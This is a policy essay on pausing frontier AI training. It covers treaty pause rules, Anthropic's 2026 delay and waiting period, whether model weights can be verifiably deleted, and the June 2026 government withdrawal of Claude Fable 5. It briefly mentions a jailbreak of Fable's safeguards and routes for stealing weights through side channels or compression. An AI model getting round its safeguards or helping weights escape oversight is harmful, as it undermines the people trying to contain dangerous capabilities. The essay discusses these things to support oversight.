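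Another difficulty is that the United States and China, the first members of the treaty's Executive Council, can each veto the technical staff's decisions. The United States could presumably veto a pause on an American run, and China could veto the decision to let it resume. The draft doesn't specify whether a pause takes effect while a member considers a veto. It does let the head of the technical staff change the compute thresholds immediately if inaction would be a security risk, and these changes expire after 30 days unless the Council approves them. Pause orders could work the same way, so that no government could block the first few weeks of a pause.

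The order covers training but doesn't mention the use of existing checkpoints. The staff can ask for copies of them, but the pause would not clearly stop the company from using its own copies.

Under a separate rule, any member country that discovers a run above a threshold must report it to the technical staff and halt it, and the run can resume only with their approval. The rule depends on the size of the run, so nobody has to judge what the model can do. It could apply to a project that grew past its approved limit or to one that nobody had reported.

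This rule also has gaps. It sets no deadline for the report, and it requires the country that discovers a run to halt it, which a government can't do on another country's territory without using force. And it doesn't distinguish between the two main thresholds. Approval after the fact makes sense for an unreported run of 5 × 10^22 FLOP, since the staff could have approved it beforehand. But a run above 10^24 FLOP is prohibited, so letting it resume would seem to require one of the treaty's special exceptions.

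### What the companies have promised and done

Anthropic's first safety policy, in 2023, committed the company to pause training if its models became more capable than its safeguards could handle. In February 2026 the company removed its commitments to pause unilaterally. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes, 2026) relays the company's argument that a pause by one laboratory "would change who the front-runner is" but would not bring about the missing wider deliberation. Amodei still wrote in November that stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and because the benefits are great. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely.

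A promise made in advance is most useful when stopping has become inconvenient, and a company that decides case by case gives outsiders little to hold it to. After Anthropic temporarily changed its pace earlier this year, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a non-profit on AI standards, told Fortune (2026) that the changes were a good first step, but that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions. Karpf goes further and argues that a developer's moral concerns can't be reconciled with its financial interests, so the industry can't be relied on to restrain itself.

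Anthropic has nevertheless slowed down voluntarily. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called in September for slower progress in capabilities so that work on preventing harm could keep up. On 30 November he announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve alignment and weight security. No incident had prompted the delay. The company will extend it if progress on safety is unsatisfactory by January, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

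This is a decision not to start a run, so it is easier than stopping one halfway. It also puts the burden of proof on the developer, since training can't begin until the company has met a higher standard. But Anthropic itself decides whether it has met that standard. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a forum post that reproduces the announcement, asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent the time on post-training anyway. Another reader replied that somebody would probably blow the whistle on a fake pause. An embedded evaluator with access to the training schedule could check whether the pause had changed Anthropic's plans.

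Amodei calls six weeks a very substantial delay, because leading American companies rarely lead one another by more than a few months. Anthropic's shares still rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, though other news may have contributed.

The six-week delay will probably do little to postpone dangerous capabilities, mainly because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime. Lifland, writing for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, reports that the group's model gives a median effect of two to three days, which he thinks is slightly too low. The estimate comes from one group's model of a very uncertain process, and it doesn't measure the value of better security or alignment, which was Anthropic's stated purpose.

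Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day waiting period after it trains a model that advances the frontier. During this period, it will not use the model for research on making future models more capable, which gives testers time to examine it first. The waiting period starts automatically, whether or not anyone has found a problem.

| Measure | Estimated delay to full automation of AI research | Estimated delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
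|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait after each new model | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait, which Amodei proposes as law | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

These are Lifland's median estimates, and they assume the wait applies throughout the period when AI speeds up its own development. A short wait can have more effect than a single six-week delay because it recurs with every new model. Lifland welcomes the experiment, partly as practice for longer waits. Häggström (2026) finds it hopelessly inadequate in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He supposes there might be six more generations of Claude before AI reaches a critical level, in which case six waits of 14 days would add up to only 84 days. He thinks the right response to a danger of this size is to stop altogether.

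OpenAI's written commitment is narrower. The 2025 version of its framework requires the company to halt development of a model at its Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards. The framework also lets OpenAI relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable protection, as long as OpenAI says so publicly and keeps its own safeguards stronger than the competitor's. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared safety standards and evolving limits on how intelligent AI systems may become on the day of Anthropic's announcement.

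Under its first framework, in 2024, Google DeepMind would put development or deployment on hold, or introduce extra measures, if a model reached a warning threshold before the right precautions were ready. The company doesn't appear to have announced a pause like those of its rivals this autumn. According to Goertzel (2026), in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”*, its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, supported Amodei's September call for a slowdown, though more cautiously than Altman did.

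### Whether pauses hold back safety work

A pause could also slow down safety researchers, who need capable models to study, depending on what it covers. Anthropic's waiting period applies only to research on capabilities, so its staff can use a new model for safety work from the first day. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that during the delay, the company has also moved more than 100 technical employees from advancing its models to projects such as alignment.

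While testing its defences during its September pause, OpenAI found a serious flaw in Brotli, a widely used program for compressing data, and reported it. Brotli's developers have since released corrected versions. The staff of a paused project could do similarly useful security work, as long as the overseer lets them run the model in an isolated environment.

### If competitors keep going

Axios describes the leading laboratories as being in a prisoner's dilemma. Each may think it is better off continuing no matter what the others do, even if they would all be safer slowing down together. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

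A commenter on StanislavKrym's post uses rough numbers to defend Anthropic's refusal to stop alone. If a company thinks AI has an 80% chance of going well in its own hands and 60% in a rival's, stopping lowers the odds. But the rival may believe the same about itself. They can't both be right, and if each acts on its own estimate, neither will stop. The argument also relies on a developer's opinion of its own safety, the judgement outsiders have most reason to doubt.

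This objection is much weaker for most supervised projects. If the invented company loses three weeks, no foreign rival gains a strategic lead, because larger developers passed its level of general ability long ago. The company might lose customers to a competitor, but an overseer can reduce that unfairness by applying the same rules to both.

For frontier AI, the obvious answer is a joint pause. Fudan University describes a proposal for leading laboratories in several countries to stop at the same time, subject to effective verification. Barnett likewise concludes that countries can't sustain restraint for long unless they can check on one another. Governments could start with their own companies, and the AI Futures Project thinks the United States could already require its companies to slow down, with little preparation. Lifland proposes that the country pause research as soon as possible,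 partly to show China that it is serious, and then try to negotiate. If the talks failed, he would resume as slowly as possible without letting China take the lead.

Timing also affects how much a pause can achieve. Barnett points out that a frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. An overseer who stops a project before the dangerous ability appears has to control one large training run. By day seven, the invented company's overseer also has to account for every copy of the weights.

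## What to do with models and findings that already exist

Stopping a project does not remove what it has already produced. By day seven, the invented company has a partly trained model, several earlier checkpoints, the data and code that produced them, and a team that knows what worked. The overseer needs different measures for the files and for the team's knowledge, because the team will still know what worked after the files are deleted, and a confidentiality agreement won't stop someone who steals a file from using it.

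| What remains | Why it matters | Measure that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Latest weights | Anyone with a copy can use the dangerous skill now | Locked storage, limits on use, or deletion |
| Earlier checkpoints | They may lack the skill but could gain it with a little more training | The same storage, with a harmless one kept for a restart |
| Training data | Somebody could train a second model on it | Restricted access, especially to any batch that caused the skill |
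| Methods | They make the result cheaper to repeat | Withholding the details |
| Staff knowledge | It leaves when people change jobs | Confidentiality duties and interviews |

### Why a trained model is hard to take back

Barnett argues that governments should act before a dangerous model exists, because training a frontier model takes so many chips that it is hard to hide, while running one takes only a few.

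Copying a model is also easy. The weights of the largest open models fill about one terabyte, which a 10-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer in less than 15 minutes. Ordinary training already creates many copies, because developers spread a model across many chips and save checkpoints.

A developer could delete every copy of a model's weights and still be unable to prove it to a rival government. Even tamper-proof logs of the whole run wouldn't be enough, because somebody might have extracted the weights through a side channel, for example by measuring how much power a chip draws as it computes. The developer could do this much more easily than an outside thief. Barnett calls verifiable deletion of weights an unsolved problem.

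If nobody can confirm that a model is gone, governments have to watch the people who might run it. At a minimum, Barnett would have them monitor what the developer runs on its chips and guard against leaks. If a copy left before the monitoring began, that could be too late, and governments would have to watch small clusters too. A cluster of 16 H100s, which the draft treaty leaves unmonitored, has 1.28 terabytes of memory, enough to hold a one-terabyte model. The exemption is therefore safe only as long as nobody has trained a model that is too dangerous to run on a cluster that size.

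Barnett's argument is about models that could cause catastrophic harm, or that someone could modify or use to build a model that would. The invented company's model is probably far less dangerous, but its overseer has the same practical problem with copies.

### A well-guarded developer

The argument is weakest when a single developer holds the only copies and somebody has logged every checkpoint from the start. Suppose the invented company had trained its model in one locked room. A run of 5 × 10^22 FLOP would typically produce a model with about 20 billion weights, or about 40 gigabytes. If the overseer had capped outgoing network traffic at one gigabyte a day, sending out a full copy would take 40 days, and the run has lasted only seven. The log would contain a hash of each checkpoint (a short fingerprint computed from the file), so the overseer could check off each one as the company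 deleted it.

This wouldn't prove that no copy survived. Barnett cites research on compressing weights to make them easier to steal, and a tenfold compression would cut the 40 days to four. Somebody could also carry the weights out on a hard drive. But a domestic overseer doesn't need the certainty that a rival superpower would demand. If logs and searches reduced the chance of a surviving copy from, say, 20% to 2%, deletion would have removed most of the risk.

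Better hashing would not reveal stolen copies of a model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes secure hardware that could hash a model's weights to show that a developer had trained, tested and deployed the same model. The paper estimates that this hardware is one to four years away and leaves open whether existing chips could be made secure enough. Even a perfect version would identify only models run on that hardware, and a stolen copy would be elsewhere.

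Removing individual records from trained models presents a similar difficulty. *Unlearning at Scale* (2025) explains that deleting a record from one store does not show that it is gone from backups, caches and other checkpoints. An auditor can confirm that somebody followed a deletion procedure, which is useful but weaker than confirming that nothing is left.

So Barnett's conclusion holds for rival states but is too pessimistic for a cooperative company under a domestic overseer. But projects that become dangerous partway through are the least likely to have had such good security. The invented company's reviewers thought its project was low-risk, so they had no reason to lock the room or cap the traffic. They could still have required a log of every checkpoint, every copy and who made it. Hashing a 40-gigabyte file takes about a minute, so this is a reasonable condition even for the lowest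 risk tier.

### Storage, use and deletion

| Option | What it prevents | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Locked storage | Everyday use and casual copying | Theft, or a later decision by the owner to use the model |
| Internal use only | Misuse by customers | Theft, misuse by staff, and harmful actions by the model itself |
| Access for vetted users | Use by most attackers | Misuse by an approved user; disputes over who qualifies |
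| Deletion | Any further use of the known copies | Unknown copies, and retraining with the same data and code |
| Withholding methods | Quick imitation | Independent rediscovery, and staff who take their knowledge elsewhere |

Deleting a model destroys evidence that reviewers need to find out what caused the skill, even though deletion sounds like the safest choice. The EcoHealth case showed how hard it is to settle a dispute once the records are missing. The invented company's overseer should have it delete spare copies immediately and keep one copy of each checkpoint under restricted access until the re-review is over. If the project then ends, the overseer can decide whether anyone has a good enough reason to keep the remaining copies.

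The company doesn't have to keep the weights locked up forever. Its model is well ahead of the best downloadable one at breaking into programs, but downloadable models will improve, and once they catch up, a leak would do little extra harm. Until then, locking up the weights gives people time to repair their software. Barnett's catastrophic models are different, because a leak of one might never become harmless.

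Employees at Anthropic and OpenAI are now debating the second option, internal use. In November, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many staff at the two companies no longer believe their most powerful internal models can be safely released. More than two dozen people described the debates. Some employees want to keep future frontier models internal, and others want to stop training new ones altogether.

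Using a model only internally preserves many of its benefits. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and the public can have the proof without access to the model. But unreleased models also caused some of the industry's worst incidents, including the Hugging Face break-in. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility starts in training.

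Anthropic earns money by releasing models, so this position is convenient for it, but the Hugging Face case supports the position. Barnett's paper adds another reason: a model that can automate AI research could speed up the development of more dangerous models even if it runs only inside the company.

Outsiders also find it harder to see what happens to a model that never goes on sale. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research organisation, wants mandatory incident reports and greater visibility into internal deployments. An overseer who allows internal use could require the company to list each new use and get approval for any that gives the model more tools.

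Anthropic tried vetted access with Project Glasswing, which gave selected companies and agencies its Mythos models so they could fix flaws in their own systems. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that such access can help defenders worldwide, but that who gets it has remained contentious. Because the developer keeps the weights, it can cut off a user who abuses the model, but it can't take back what the user has already learned.

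Withholding methods works best when few people know them and the details matter. The bird flu dispute showed that it also requires a system for giving the details to people with good reason to have them. The invented company might withhold its data but tell other developers that this kind of data had produced a hacking skill, so that they could test for it.

Staff knowledge is the hardest to control. Barnett suggests that governments could keep track of researchers and interview them regularly about their work. Fairly few people can advance the frontier, so a secret programme might struggle to recruit them without anyone noticing. Monitoring people is much less practical for fine-tuning, which many engineers can do, and it would achieve little if AI systems were doing the research.

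### The June 2026 withdrawal

The US government has already forced a company to withdraw a finished model. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use, while only a few Glasswing partners could use Mythos. Three days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny both models to all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone.

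Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter gave no details of the security concern. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) relays the government's case as described by David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser. Sacks said that a trusted partner had demonstrated a way past Fable's safeguards (a jailbreak) that could help make a cyber weapon work. He said the government resorted to export controls only after Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model.

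Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and had turned up only minor, previously known flaws. It later added that the partner was Amazon and that in one case Fable had written code showing how to exploit a flaw, which its first statement had not mentioned. But Anthropic also gave the task to at least eight other models, including its small Haiku 4.5, and all of them could produce the same demonstration. If Anthropic's own tests are right, the withdrawal kept very little from attackers, at least with respect to the reported jailbreak.

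The legal basis was an "is informed" letter, which Commerce uses to tell a company privately that it now needs a licence to export something. Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly for chip exports to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the two provisions the letter cited. One concerns military-intelligence users from certain countries, such as Russia and China, although the order covered foreigners from all countries. The other allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

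The main legal doubt is whether using a model counts as exporting it. Releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can count as an export, but Fable's users received only answers, not the weights. Commerce has previously said that potential access to a technology is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. Commerce could argue that a foreign laboratory might train its own model on Fable's answers. Harvard Law Review finds this unconvincing, because the rules don't treat giving a foreigner the compiled version of a program as an export of this kind, even though an expert can partly reconstruct the source code from it. Rozenshtein thinks export controls would most clearly fit the weights themselves. He also points out that the House passed a bill in January to cover remote access, apparently believing that existing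 law did not.

The withdrawal lasted 18 days. Commerce lifted the licence requirement on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the reported method in more than 99% of cases, though it also blocks harmless requests more often. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to important new models.

The delay may have had another purpose. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* quotes an official saying the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its national-security systems, perhaps within weeks. That would be a better reason than the jailbreak, because it concerns what the model can do rather than one way around its safeguards. But it would also be a reason to restrict other companies' models with similar abilities, and Rozenshtein reports that the government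 had no plans to do that.

The order could also have kept out some of the researchers Anthropic needed to fix the problem. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, say it locked out most of the engineers at American laboratories, because up to 70% of technical staff are foreign-born. This is probably an exaggeration, since the order did not cover citizens or lawful permanent residents. They also point out that the Chinese company Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.2 the day after the order. Z.ai must have trained the model well before then, but the order helped it advertise a product that Washington could not switch off.

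Much of the later criticism concerns the process. Ten days before the letter, a presidential order had said that it did not authorise mandatory licensing of AI models. Writing in Lawfare in October, Conner calls the result a "de facto" licensing system. Its unpublished rules leave questions open, including whether companies may share models with foreign governments, which could affect testing by bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute.

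In an earlier article for the Center for American Progress, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), Conner accepts that restricting Mythos may have been legitimate but worries that secret rules let a president favour friendly companies. He wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict models, with public disclosure and review by the courts. The Cato Institute (2026), a free-market think tank that seldom agrees with the Center for American Progress on regulation, calls the arrangement "a licensing system in disguise" and considers it worse than formal licensing because companies have almost no way to dispute a decision. Anthropic itself says the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a clear and fair law.

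An overseer of a supervised project could avoid most of these complaints by giving written reasons and conditions for restoring access. It could also limit the order to the specific problem. If the worry is one jailbreak, the developer might be able to block that method within days and leave the rest of the service running.

### Weights that anyone can download

Anthropic could withdraw Fable within hours because every request went through computers it controlled or could cut off. If it had published the weights, the same letter would have achieved very little. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) explains that export controls can work only at certain chokepoints after publication. Anthropic's new filter would have been useless too, because anyone with the weights can run the model without such restrictions, as a separate article in Just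 Security notes.

An article in Tech Policy Press argues that governments should restrict open models that fail a safety review, though it quotes the reporter Tony Peng's objection that weights spread around the world within minutes, so an American ban would stop only legitimate users. A ban might still deter casual users by getting the model off popular hosting sites. But it would do little to stop capable attackers who had already downloaded a copy, and those are the people overseers have most reason to worry about.

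American law may not allow much more. *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) finds that recent rulings have left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models. Whether weights count as speech under the First Amendment is also unclear, but *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system either way.

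Developers should therefore test an open model before anyone publishes it, as OpenAI did when it fine-tuned gpt-oss to be as dangerous as possible. Publishing a model from a supervised project should require separate approval, based on tests of the exact version the team wants to release. Some research groups post checkpoints online for other scientists to study. If the invented company had done this during its run, the day-six version would already have been public when the tester raised the alarm on day seven.
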